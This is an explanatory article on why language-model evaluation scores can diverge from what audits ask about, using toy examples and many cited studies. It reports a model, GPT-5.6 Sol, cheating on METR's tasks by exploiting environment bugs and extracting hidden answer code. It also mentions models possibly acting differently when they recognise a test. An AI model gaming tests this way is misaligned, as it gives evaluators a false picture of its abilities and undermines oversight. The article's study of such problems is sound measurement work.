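# When an evaluation score measures something other than what the audit asks about

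## What a score summarises and what an audit asks

To evaluate a language model, someone gives it a set of prompts or tasks, labels each response (correct, refused, biased) and computes a number from the labels. Developers, regulators and outside researchers rely on such numbers when they audit a model to learn something specific about its behaviour, such as whether a hint in the question changes its answers or whether it has stopped helping with a whole topic. The *object* of the audit is the quantity that the audit's claim is about. The *score* is the single number that the auditor computes from the labelled responses and reports as the result. Sometimes the two are the same quantity. When they differ, a larger test makes the score more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the object.

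METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had this problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced it, defines it as the time humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. METR detected cheating on its software tasks more often with Sol than with any other public model it had run on the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment, or uses strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

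METR had to decide how to count cheating attempts. Its *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's standard method, about 71 hours if METR discards those attempts, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes.

A toy case shows where the spread comes from. Suppose a model attempts one task 100 times. It solves the task honestly 30 times, fails honestly 30 times and cheats 40 times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (30 of the remaining 60) if the evaluator drops the cheating runs. The horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, so this task is beyond the horizon under the first scoring method, inside it under the second and exactly on it under the third. The model's behaviour is the same in each case, but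 the first rate measures how often it finishes the task within the rules, the second how often it gets a pass by any means, and the third how often it succeeds when it does not cheat.

METR mainly wanted to measure capability, meaning roughly what the model can do by honest work. None of the three rules measures that, because nobody knows how the cheating attempts would have gone without the cheating. Counting them all as failures assumes the model would have failed every time, and counting them as successes assumes it would always have succeeded. Discarding them assumes the honest runs are a fair guide to how the others would have gone, and it left METR with no runs for several informative long tasks. METR calls none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and on the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the state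 of the art.

METR's 95% interval runs from 5 to 40 hours when cheating counts as failure, and from 13 to 11,400 hours when METR discards the cheating runs. Each interval covers only the uncertainty that remains after choosing a rule for handling cheating, so a reader who saw only "5 to 40 hours" would not know that another defensible way of scoring the same runs gives 270 hours.

### From behaviour to a published number

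Cheating made the choice of rule visible at METR, but every evaluation contains a series of such choices.

A score depends first on which prompts are in the test. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The two can differ, and an evaluator has to calculate them differently. The questions may also be skewed in a way that isn't obvious from the test's subject. In *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 benchmarks, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its questions use numbers that suit hand arithmetic, so results on it would not predict performance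 on larger numbers.

METR has since changed its own prompts. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment than on coding. In one task they had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. A time horizon that METR computes from automatically checkable software tasks therefore measures ability at that sort of work.

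A model's response to a question can vary with random sampling, the wording of the instructions and the software around the model. METR believes that the prompts in its own test software and the wording of task instructions can influence how often a model cheats. An auditor who tests one wording has measured the model's behaviour only under that wording.

Then a *scorer* labels each response. The scorer may be a fixed rule, a classifier, a person or another language model, and the labels it can choose from limit what the score can show. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% use a pass-or-fail rate as their main or only metric. Such a rate can count a mildly rude reply and a set of weapon instructions as one failure each.

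An *inclusion rule* determines which responses count toward the score and its denominator. METR's option of discarding the cheating runs is one example. Another is the common practice of dropping answers that a program can't parse, which is harmless only if those answers resemble the rest.

Averaging brings in weights, whether or not anyone chose them. Most scores give every prompt equal weight, while real users ask for some things far more often than for others. Yu and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the share of harmful prompts that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model from Anthropic, refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 95.1% of prompts for hateful or toxic content. Those rates are less than three points apart. But the hateful requests were also nearly three times as common in the conversation data, and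 after the correction the estimated exposure is about 7 per 100,000 queries against 1 per 100,000 for self-harm. (The correction takes every non-refusal to be harmful, which is an assumption of its own.)

Some scores are more complex than a plain average. To compute its time horizon, METR takes the model's average success rate on each task, fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the rates, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, as Witkin explains in *Against the METR graph*, a critique of the measure. The result still depends entirely on the labels, but the dependence is harder to see.

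Audits usually end in a comparison between models, between groups of users, or between prompts with and without some feature. A rule about which runs to include can distort that comparison in ways that are hard to spot. If an evaluator discards cheating runs, and one model cheats mostly on long tasks while another hardly cheats at all, the two models' time horizons are no longer based on the same tasks.

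Last, somebody names the result. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were synonymous with capabilities, so a good score on mathematics problems becomes "mathematical reasoning". The name "time horizon" can also mislead. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that the horizon does not measure continuous runtime. A horizon of 11 hours refers to tasks that take a human 11 hours, and the model may need far less time or far more.

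### A gap that more data will not close

Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. Auditors of the model's behaviour want to know some feature of this distribution, which we can write as a function $T(p)$. If they want to know whether a cue makes the model refuse, $T(p)$ is the refusal rate on prompts with the cue minus the refusal rate on matching prompts without it.

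For the score, let $g(y)$ be the label that the scoring rule assigns, for example 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else, and let $I$ be the set of cases that the inclusion rule admits. In the simplest case the score is the average label over those cases:

$$\hat{S} = \frac{1}{|I|} \sum_{i \in I} g(y_i)$$

As the auditor adds prompts of the same kind and draws more responses, $\hat{S}$ settles down to a limit $S(p)$. There is a *score-object mismatch* if $S(p) \neq T(p)$: the score would differ from the object even with unlimited data and a scorer that follows its rules perfectly. (The phrase is a description, not an established term.)

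"Unlimited data" here means more of the same data. Different data, such as a record of which prompts contained the cue, can fix the mismatch and is often the remedy. A difference in units alone is harmless, since we can convert minutes into hours. The mismatch is serious when two models have the same $S$ but different $T$, because then no conversion can recover $T$ from $S$.

### Three models that all score 10%

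Suppose an auditor has 100 prompts divided evenly into ten *prompt families*, which are sets of prompts that share a topic, task or structure. In each family, exactly one prompt contains a cue, such as a remark that the user is a journalist. The auditor runs three models on the prompts and counts refusals.

Model A refuses one prompt in each family, with no pattern to which one. Model B refuses all ten prompts in one family and answers everything else. Model C refuses the one prompt in each family that contains the cue. Each model refuses 10 prompts out of 100, so each scores 10%.

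| Model | Overall refusal rate | Highest rate in any family | Prompts with the cue | Prompts without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 10% (1 of 10) | 10% (9 of 90) |
| B | 10% | 100% | 10% (1 of 10) | 10% (9 of 90) |
| C | 10% | 10% | 100% (10 of 10) | 0% (0 of 90) |

(For A, the table assumes that one of its ten refusals happens to fall on a prompt with the cue, which is the average result if A picks at random.)

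If the auditor wants to know how often each model refuses prompts from this set, 10% is the correct answer and there is no mismatch. If the auditor wants to know whether a model has stopped engaging with some topic, the overall score can't distinguish B from the others, but a breakdown by family can. That breakdown can't distinguish C from A, since both refuse exactly one prompt in every family. Telling them apart requires tagging the prompts that contain the cue, which an auditor who never thought of the cue won't have done.

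Adding more prompts of the same design would make the estimates more precise but leave the three models tied. With 100 prompts, a standard 95% interval around 10% runs from about 5.5% to 17.4%. With 100,000, it would run from about 9.8% to 10.2%.

They would not stay tied in use, though. If half of all real requests contained the cue, C would refuse half of them and A would still refuse about a tenth. If B's bad family made up 1% of real requests, B would refuse 1%. So even when an audit is concerned only with an overall refusal rate, the score can give the wrong figure if the relevant rate is the one users will encounter.

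An auditor could also make the opposite mistake and see C's pattern in what is really A. This is very unlikely with a cue the auditor chose beforehand, because if A picks one prompt per family at random, all ten refusals land on the prompts with the cue about once in ten billion tries. But an auditor who tries hundreds of features in search of one that A's ten refusals share may well find one. A feature found this way needs a test on fresh prompts. Reading individual responses is still a good way to get the idea for a tag, provided the auditor chooses the cases with some care.

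### Noise, scorer error and gaming

Other things can also put a wrong number in a report, and the remedies differ. Let $\hat{S}$ now come from a real scorer, one that makes mistakes, and let $\tilde{S}$ be the value that it would settle on with unlimited data. The total error then splits into three parts:

$$\hat{S} - T = (\hat{S} - \tilde{S}) + (\tilde{S} - S) + (S - T)$$

The difference $\hat{S} - \tilde{S}$ is sampling noise, and it shrinks as the data grow. *Measured or Real?* (2026) similarly models each measurement as a target value plus replicate noise. In its application to language models, a replicate is a prompt configuration, which pairs one wording of the instructions with one order of the answer options, and the target is the mean over all such configurations. That mean is sensible to estimate, but it is the wrong target for an audit of whether the order of options changes the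 answer, because the effect of order is part of the noise term.

Scorer error is $\tilde{S} - S$. It can also persist with unlimited data. For example, a classifier that overlooks polite refusals will keep overlooking them however many responses it scores. A better scorer removes this error, but a mismatch remains even when every label is correct, as in the three-model example.

METR's case contains both problems. METR writes that the measurement depends heavily on its "detection and treatment of cheating attempts". If METR's checks miss an attempt, it gets the wrong label, which is scorer error. Even if METR caught every attempt, it would still have to choose among the same three rules for treating them, and that choice depends on what the measurement is supposed to mean.

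Gaming is harder to place because it is more a cause of error than a part of it. A model, or its developer, games a metric by raising the score without improving what the score is meant to track. Yu and colleagues warn that fixed safety metrics invite this, citing Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Sol's cheating is a clear example, because counting it as success moves the score away from honest capability. But models A, B and C have not gamed any metric, and no one has trained them against the refusal score. The mismatch in their case comes from arithmetic alone, so showing that nobody is gaming a metric does not show that it fits the audit.

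Whether cheating spoils a score depends on what the score is meant to measure. The runs that spoiled the capability estimate are the data for an audit of how often Sol cheats.

### Estimands and construct validity

In statistics, an *estimand* is the quantity that a study sets out to estimate. *What Is Your Estimand?* (Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart, 2021) urges social scientists to state it in precise terms that exist outside any statistical model, and argues that researchers take great care over how to estimate but much less over what to estimate. If a researcher defines the goal entirely inside a model, for instance as "the coefficient in this regression", its connection to theory is questionable at best. The object of an audit is an estimand in this sense. "The refusal rate on our benchmark" has the same weakness as the regression coefficient, because the procedure that produces it also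 defines it.

The same records can yield two valid estimands. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026), a paper on comparing models from usage logs, defines the marginal value of a model $a$ as the average outcome if the whole target population used it, and the context-conditional value $q(x,a)$ as the average outcome in one particular context $x$. The marginal value is the average of $q(x,a)$ over contexts. Models A, B and C have the same marginal refusal rate on the test set but very different conditional rates. The best defence of the single score is that someone who must pick one model for everybody, and whose test prompts resemble real use, needs the marginal value. A table of conditional rates would mostly distract them. The paper also treats the marginal value as the main target for comparing a fixed set of models. Averages become a problem when the claim is about what happens in some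 contexts and not in others.

*Construct validity* is an older and wider idea from psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure things they could not check directly, such as personality. For language models, Bean and colleagues define it as the degree to which a benchmark score supports claims about the phenomenon it targets. They break a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim about the phenomenon. In the GSM8K benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is solving grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer.

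A mismatch is a gap between the score and the estimand, a quantity that someone can write down. Construct validity also covers the step from that quantity to the trait, which may have no formula. Suppose the auditor of model C finds the cue, adds the tag and reports a difference of 100 percentage points in refusals. The score now matches the estimand. If the auditor then calls the result "hostility to journalists", that is a further claim, and the refusals alone don't support it, because the model might refuse any prompt that mentions an occupation.

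Safety audits are especially vulnerable at this step. Yu and colleagues describe a benchmark score as a "proxy-of-a-proxy" because the benchmark's designers first replace an abstract idea such as safety with a set of scenarios, then replace the model's behaviour in those scenarios with a number. Since a benchmark measures resistance to specific prompts, they advise designers to report the "observed frequency" of unsafe behaviour on those prompts, not its "probability".

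## Conditional behaviour hidden in an average

The observed frequency of refusals on a benchmark is an average over its prompts, and a model may treat some of those prompts very differently from others. A model shows a *conditional pattern* when its behaviour changes with a feature of the input or setting, such as a cue, a language or the order of options. Let $p_c$ be the refusal rate in condition $c$, and let $w_c$ be the share of scored responses that come from that condition. The score is then

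$$S = \sum_c w_c \, p_c$$

With only two conditions, prompts without a cue (0) and prompts with it (1), this becomes

$$S = p_0 + w_1 (p_1 - p_0)$$

An audit of the cue is meant to find the contrast $p_1 - p_0$, but even an auditor who knows $S$ and $w_1$ has only one equation for two unknown rates. Suppose half the prompts contain the cue and the model refuses 50% overall. It might refuse half of each kind, or every prompt with the cue and none without it, or the reverse, so the contrast could be anything from −100 to +100 points. If a tenth of the prompts contain the cue and the model refuses 10% overall, as in the three-model example, the contrast could be anything from about −11 to +100 points. Only an overall score of exactly 0% or 100% determines the contrast, which must then be zero because both rates are the same.

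An auditor who knows which prompts contain the cue can report the behaviour's rate with the cue and its rate without it. If only the share of prompts containing the cue is known, scores from two test sets with different shares are enough to solve for both rates, provided the rates are the same in both sets.

### One accuracy figure, two very different rates

In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) tested open-weight models on small spelling tasks, including judging whether a string reads the same forwards and backwards. On English words, with no worked examples in the prompt, the small model Qwen3.5-2B was right on 43.0% of palindromes and 96.5% of other words. Nearly all of its errors were palindromes it failed to accept, but the average of 69.75% does not show this. The much larger Gemma4-31B had a milder version of the same pattern, with 68.5% on palindromes and 100% on other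 words.

The test weighted the two kinds of word equally by design, with 200 palindromes and 200 other words. If only a tenth of the words were palindromes, Qwen3.5-2B would score about 91% without behaving any differently. A program that always answers "no" would score 90% on that set and 50% on the balanced one. A model that was right 69.75% of the time on both kinds of word would score 69.75% on either set.

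Changes can also cancel out in an average. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examines whether training a model to be less biased about one attribute makes it more biased about others. The pooled results show no such spillover, but the results split by context show significant deterioration on ambiguous questions about physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

A steady total score is weak evidence that results on individual prompts haven't changed. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports an experiment on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers. Replacing the judge GPT-4.1 with a Gemini model moved the total by 0.18 points but changed the outcome on 38.3% of prompts, about twice the share that changed between two runs with GPT-4.1.

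### How the mix can reverse a comparison

Take two new models, D and E, and two kinds of prompt, plain and emotionally charged.

| Model | Refuses plain prompts | Refuses charged prompts | Prompts it received | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10% | 60% | 20 plain, 80 charged | 50% (2 + 48 of 100) |
| E | 20% | 70% | 80 plain, 20 charged | 30% (16 + 14 of 100) |

D refuses less often than E in each condition but more often overall. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within every group disappears or reverses in the pooled data. The overall scores also don't show how the models react to charged prompts, since the difference in refusal rate between charged and other prompts is 50 points for both.

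If $w_D$ and $w_E$ are the shares of charged prompts that the two models received, the gap between their scores, in percentage points, is

$$S_D - S_E = -10 + 50\,(w_D - w_E)$$

Behaviour accounts for −10 points of the difference and the prompt mix for +30, which turns a 10-point advantage for D into a 20-point disadvantage. If both models receive the same mix, D scores 10 points lower, whatever the mix is. An ordinary benchmark gives every model the same prompts, so this reversal can't happen there as long as the score includes every response.

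AUROC, a common measure of methods that flag a model's likely errors, lacks that protection. It is the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher warning value than a randomly chosen right one. When an evaluator pools several tasks, many of these pairs combine a wrong answer from one task with a right answer from another. Suppose half the answers in each of two equally large tasks are wrong. One method ranks the answers perfectly within each task, but gives every answer in the second task a higher value than any answer in the first. It gets all the within-task pairs right but only half of the cross-task pairs, so its pooled AUROC is 0.75. A rival method that gets 0.8 on every kind of pair has a higher pooled AUROC, even though it ranks answers less accurately within each task.

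This example is a special case of a construction by Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* They also looked for such reversals in 11,019 saved answers from Stable LM 2 12B on four tasks, using 35 methods of estimating uncertainty. In the data held back for confirmation, one method won on every task in 239 comparisons, and 66 of these reversed under some mix of the tasks. All 66 reversals disappeared once they put each method's values on a common scale across tasks. The reversals also depend on what counts as a correct answer. Of 62 reversals they found in the first part of the data, only 13 held up in the second part under all three definitions of correctness they tried.

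### When models receive different mixes

The mix of messages can differ between models in interactive tests. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) uses a language model to play the user for up to six turns. The simulator and the scenarios are the same for every model under test, but the simulator adapts its messages to each model's replies. A model whose replies upset the simulated user could face more charged messages than other models. Giving each scenario equal weight at least keeps the mix of scenarios the same. If every message counts equally, a model that gets into long, heated conversations will have more charged messages in its average. Those extra messages distort an audit of how models respond to a given message, but an audit of how whole conversations turn out should include them.

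Filtering can also produce different mixes from identical prompts. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) looks at tests of whether a model's answer really follows from the reasoning it writes down. Some of these tests keep only the responses with a correct answer. Let $A$ be 1 if the response passes the faithfulness test and 0 otherwise, and let $C$ be 1 if the answer is correct. The filter changes the measured rate by

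$$\Delta = P(A=1 \mid C=1) - P(A=1) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,C)}{P(C=1)}$$

Suppose a model answers 80% of problems correctly, and its reasoning passes the test on 90% of those problems and 50% of the others. Its pass rate is 82% across all problems, but 90% if only correct answers are kept. On 1,000 arithmetic problems, keeping only correct answers raised GLM-5.3's pass rate by 7.4 points. Differences in the number of operations per problem account for 42.8% of that increase, and the rest is unexplained. This filter can also leave each model with a different set of problems, as discarding cheating runs can.

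Restricting an analysis to runs that meet a condition can leave almost no data. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) examines how AI agents adjust when the choice they should favour changes. One of its analyses includes only the runs in which the agent had clearly learned the earlier preference, which leaves 2 of 16 runs for GPT-5.5 and none of 6 for Claude Opus 4.8.

An evaluator who knows the conditions can often correct for an unrepresentative mix of them by reweighting the results. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrites test questions in different styles and discards rewrites that fail a check against the original. Rewrites of easy questions pass more often, so easy questions are over-represented. The method therefore groups the original questions by difficulty, averages each model's results within each group, and weights the groups by their share of the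 original set. For D and E, weighting the two kinds of prompt equally would give refusal rates of 35% and 45%, so D would again be the model that refuses less. Reweighting can't help if a model has no responses left in one of the conditions.

### A model that always picks the same letter

Giving both orders of the answer options equal weight in an average can hide a model's bias towards one position. Language models sometimes favour an option because of its position, so test designers *counterbalance*, presenting each pair of options equally often in both orders. Suppose a dilemma sets honesty against loyalty, and a model always answers "B" regardless of content. It chooses honesty every time honesty is option B and never when honesty is option A. On average it chooses honesty 50% of the time, the same as a model that chooses honesty half the time in each order, even though its rates in the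 two orders differ by 100 percentage points.

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found this pattern in real models. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas in Korean, collected 40 one-letter answers to each, and recorded how often each model chose a designated side, $P(v_1)$. They then measured how firmly each model commits by averaging $2\,|P(v_1) - 0.5|$ over the dilemmas. This index is 1 if the model always picks the same side of each dilemma, and 0 if it splits evenly on all of them.

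Won and colleagues call a dilemma position-locked if the model's majority letter is the same in both orders of the options. On one such dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 20 draws under each order, so the dilemma contributed zero to the index. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options were swapped, and chose the same side 93% of the time.

They also tested the three least committed models under different access configurations, meaning the software used to reach the model and whether the model may reason before answering.

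| Model | Measure | Original client | Direct API | Reasoning enabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Commitment index | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| | Share of dilemmas locked | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Commitment index | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| | Share of dilemmas locked | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Commitment index | 0.06 | none | 0.63 |
| | Share of dilemmas locked | 1.00 | none | 0.22 |

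(DeepSeek-V4-Flash returns an empty answer through the API if it has no budget for reasoning.)

An auditor who used only the original clients would have called these models neutral or noncommittal. Opus's 0.34 is the average of 0.17 on the eleven locked dilemmas and 0.62 on the other seven. For the two Claude models, the index rose when access switched from the subscription client to the API, with reasoning off both times. Enabling reasoning then reduced the locking further without raising the index.

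It is not clear what in the client causes this. Won and colleagues found that adding a typical agent-style system prompt to the API calls shifted the choices of both Opus and Sonnet but did not reproduce the profile Opus had shown in the client. They also do not treat the readings with reasoning enabled as the models' "true" values.

The evidence is weaker for Sonnet than for Opus and DeepSeek. An indifferent model would appear locked on about a third of the 18 dilemmas by chance. Opus's 11 and DeepSeek's 18 are clearly above that, but Sonnet's 9 is not. The study also reports a correlation of −0.986 between locking and the index across the nine models, but much of this follows from how the index is calculated, since a locked dilemma adds almost nothing to it. The rule for which draws to include also affects the results. Opus refused to choose in 74 of 720 draws through the API and in none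 through the client, and the API figures exclude those refusals.

Counterbalancing is still the right design for measuring which side a model favours on average across both orders. It also produces the data needed to detect a lock, because every dilemma appears in both orders. Won and colleagues recommend publishing the locked share next to the index, and not interpreting a low index until the auditor has ruled out locking.

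### Plausible averages and the effect of an intervention

Some researchers use language models as stand-ins for human participants, and often check them by comparing their average answers with human averages. But the effect of an intervention is the difference between two averages, so this check may barely test whether the models reproduce it.

Nakajima (2026), in *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap*, used sixteen persona descriptions to have GPT-4.1 play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The intervention raised the chance of another round from 10% to 90%, which gives players more reason to cooperate. Nakajima tested it with two wordings of the instructions and decided in advance that average cooperation between 36% and 63% would count as plausible. Average cooperation rose from 34.9% to 43.2% under one wording and from 42.7%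 to 50.5% under the other. Three of the four averages were within the plausible range, and the lowest missed it by 1.1 points.

Passing such a check is weak evidence about the effect, because two averages inside the band can differ by up to 27 points in either direction. The panel's cooperation rose by 8.3 points under one wording and 7.8 under the other, with 95% intervals of −17.1 to +33.0 and −18.1 to +33.0. These data are compatible with a large response, no response, or a response in the wrong direction. The plausible averages therefore did not establish that the panel responds realistically, though the data do not show that it responds unrealistically either.

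The averages also hid a large difference between personas. In the condition that averaged 34.9%, the eight personas with mostly cooperative traits cooperated 61.5% of the time, and the other eight cooperated 8.3% of the time. Nakajima chose the even split, and a different one would have produced a different average. These results come from one model and one panel, and the human experiments used for comparison had different rules and payoffs.

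A much larger study, *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026), provides evidence that simulated effects can be wrong. Three older models simulated 59,508 people from 62 countries in an experiment with eleven interventions on climate attitudes and behaviour. The models' errors were 1.07 times as large as those of two standard regression methods when predicting individual responses, but 2.10 times as large when estimating the effects of the interventions.

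Li and Ji then chose between prompting strategies using only responses from people who had received no intervention, as a researcher without experimental results would have to do. The strategy that best matched those responses made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the estimated effect on behaviour rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

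Language models may still be useful for predicting effects. Nakajima cites work by Ashokkumar and colleagues, who had models forecast 469 effects from 70 survey experiments. The forecasts correlated strongly with the real effects, though they tended to be too large. A check on averages does not compare forecast effects with real ones.

### When the average is the right object

Many decisions depend on a total, and the marginal rate is the right measure for them. A company that wants to know how many requests its assistant will refuse next month doesn't need $p_1 - p_0$, provided the test has the same mix of conditions as its users' requests.

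This defence of the single score holds only if the total is all that matters. In an average, fewer refusals in one condition offset more in another. That is reasonable if all refusals are about equally harmful, but not if refusing an urgent medical question is much worse than refusing to write a poem. Nor can an average show that the model treats two groups alike.

Comparing two scores also requires a common mix of prompts. Suppose D's users do send 80% charged prompts and E's users 20%. The scores of 50% and 30% are accurate for each service's current users. But if D's owner switched to E because of these scores, refusals would rise from 50% to 60%, since D's users would still send 80% charged prompts.

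Estimating a failure rate in deployment also requires knowing the mix of prompts there. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares two well-known sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. Average text similarity was 0.18 to 0.19 among the benchmark prompts and only about 0.055 between them and the real queries. A raw failure rate on these benchmarks is therefore not an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use. Harmful prompts can be expected to differ from everyday ones, and the comparison doesn't measure how close the benchmarks are to what malicious users type.

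The choice of weights can matter even when the result is a difference between two groups. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compares how far homeowners and renters differ in an affordable-housing experiment, among real people and in simulated answers. With equal weights on the subgroups, the difference from a Qwen model was within 0.044 of the human one. With weights that matched the sample's composition, it was 0.114 away, although Qwen was still the closest of the models.

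An auditor can get the mix right by building the test from real traffic, as *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) does for one organisation's internal system. The results then apply to that organisation, and nobody has yet validated the approach in another. If the mix is uncertain, an auditor who has the separate rates can report a range. For example, if between 20% and 40% of requests are charged, D will refuse between 20% and 30% of all requests. Movahhedrad and colleagues add that the range needs a justification from outside the results, because picking a convenient range afterwards changes the claim.

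Finally, the model has to behave the same way in deployment as it did in the test. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) makes this assumption explicit when it reweights test results to match a deployment. In simplified form, with $z$ for the kind of request and $y$ for the outcome,

$$Q(z, y) = Q_Z(z)\,P(y \mid z)$$

The mix of requests $Q_Z$ may be new, but the behaviour within each kind, $P(y \mid z)$, carries over from the test unless models recognise that they are being tested and act on it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) raises this risk for its own simulated scenarios. Being in a test is then another condition that behaviour depends on, and every prompt in the test set meets it.

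Developers can check for this only indirectly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares safety evaluations with real traffic on how often the model, Beam, mentions being tested. The rates were similar except on a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Beam's developers caution that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it.

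## Withdrawal that a refusal or bias score misses

A model may stop engaging in substance with a whole prompt family while behaving normally elsewhere, as model B did in the three-model example. A breakdown by family can expose this *family-level withdrawal* only if the refusals are labelled "refusal" and stay in the data. Either condition can fail. The same label may cover both a model that politely stops working and one that carries on, or the inclusion rule may discard the responses in which the model withdrew.

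### Ending the conversation, stepping back and doing no work

When a user with a reasonable request turns abusive, an assistant can end the conversation, pause, object to the insults or keep working. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares how eight models react. Each conversation began with an ordinary coding, factual, planning or writing request. Over five turns the user went from a neutral tone through frustration and insults to sustained abuse, while the task stayed harmless. Eight scripts, each run three times in English and three times in Chinese, gave 48 conversations per model. The main results describe the reply to the fifth message.

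*Hard disengagement* is an explicit, unconditional statement that the assistant will not continue, with no way to resume. *Soft withdrawal* is any other visible step back, such as pausing, or closing the exchange while offering help later. A reply can't be both, but other labels apply independently. A reply shows *continued availability* if it explicitly offers further help or invites the user to ask for it, and it contains *task-related work* if it includes substantive code, editing, explanation, planning or facts.

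| Model (48 replies each) | Hard disengagement | Soft withdrawal | Available | Task-related work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 12 | 15 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 11 | 21 | 12 |
| Qwen3 Max | 13 | 17 | 24 | 16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10 | 12 | 25 | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 42 | 48 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 31 | 48 | 8 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0 | 14 | 48 | 44 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 3 | 40 | 38 |

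An auditor could compute three "refusal rates" from this table. If only hard disengagement counts, Gemini has the highest rate and Fable ties with GPT-5.5 at zero. If both kinds of withdrawal count, Fable has the highest rate, 42 of 48. If every reply without task-related work counts, Gemini, Fable and Opus are nearly level at 42, 41 and 40, compared with 10 for GPT-5.5 and 4 for Grok.

Even the broader withdrawal label misses some replies that did no work. Opus did no work in 40 replies, but only 31 of its replies count as soft withdrawals, so at least nine neither stepped back nor did anything for the task. By contrast, Grok had 14 soft withdrawals and 44 replies with work, so at least ten of its replies stepped back but still did some work.

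A reply that does no work may be reasonable when the message is mostly abuse, and the test ends before the user could accept an offer to resume. The judges that assigned the labels were given only one message and one reply, so the labels can't show whether the work belonged to the original task.

Three other language models applied the labels by majority vote. For six of the eight models tested, Guey and colleagues compared these labels with those of human coders using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the labels include most of the cases people found and few that they didn't. F1 was 0.836 for hard disengagement but only 0.644 to 0.675 for soft withdrawal. For the other two models, Fable and Sol, two people coded the late replies. Their agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.816 for hard disengagement and 0.686 for soft withdrawal. Fable's zero for hard disengagement is therefore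 more reliable than its 42 for soft withdrawal, because even people disagree about where soft withdrawal begins.

Averaging across turns can also hide hard disengagement. It never occurred in the first three turns, and all of Gemini's cases came in the fifth, so averaging over all five turns would lower Gemini's rate from 50% in the fifth turn to 10% overall.

Hard disengagement occurred in 30 of 192 English replies and 32 of 192 Chinese replies. All 62 cases came from four models. Guey and colleagues report that the direction of the difference varied by model, so the similar totals do not mean that each model treats the two languages alike. However, they don't report each model's rates by language, and with 24 replies per model in each language, small differences in either direction would not be surprising.

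Bias tests have similar problems with the word "refusal". *FairI Tales* (2025), a study of stereotypes in Indian contexts, counts a response as a refusal if the model declines to answer, selects both identities or selects neither. It uses the combined rate to assess how well models are aligned. This counts a model as refusing even when it applies a negative description to both groups.

A judge may also recognise only the most obvious refusals. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes models that replied that the context did not settle the question, rather than explicitly saying "I can't help". The first judge prompt often missed these replies, so the researchers wrote another for bias and toxicity items. Some of these items came from BBQ, a benchmark that tests whether models rely on stereotypes. The correct answer to BBQ's ambiguous questions is that the evidence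 is insufficient, so a high "refusal rate" on them can mean high accuracy.

### A filter that removes the evidence

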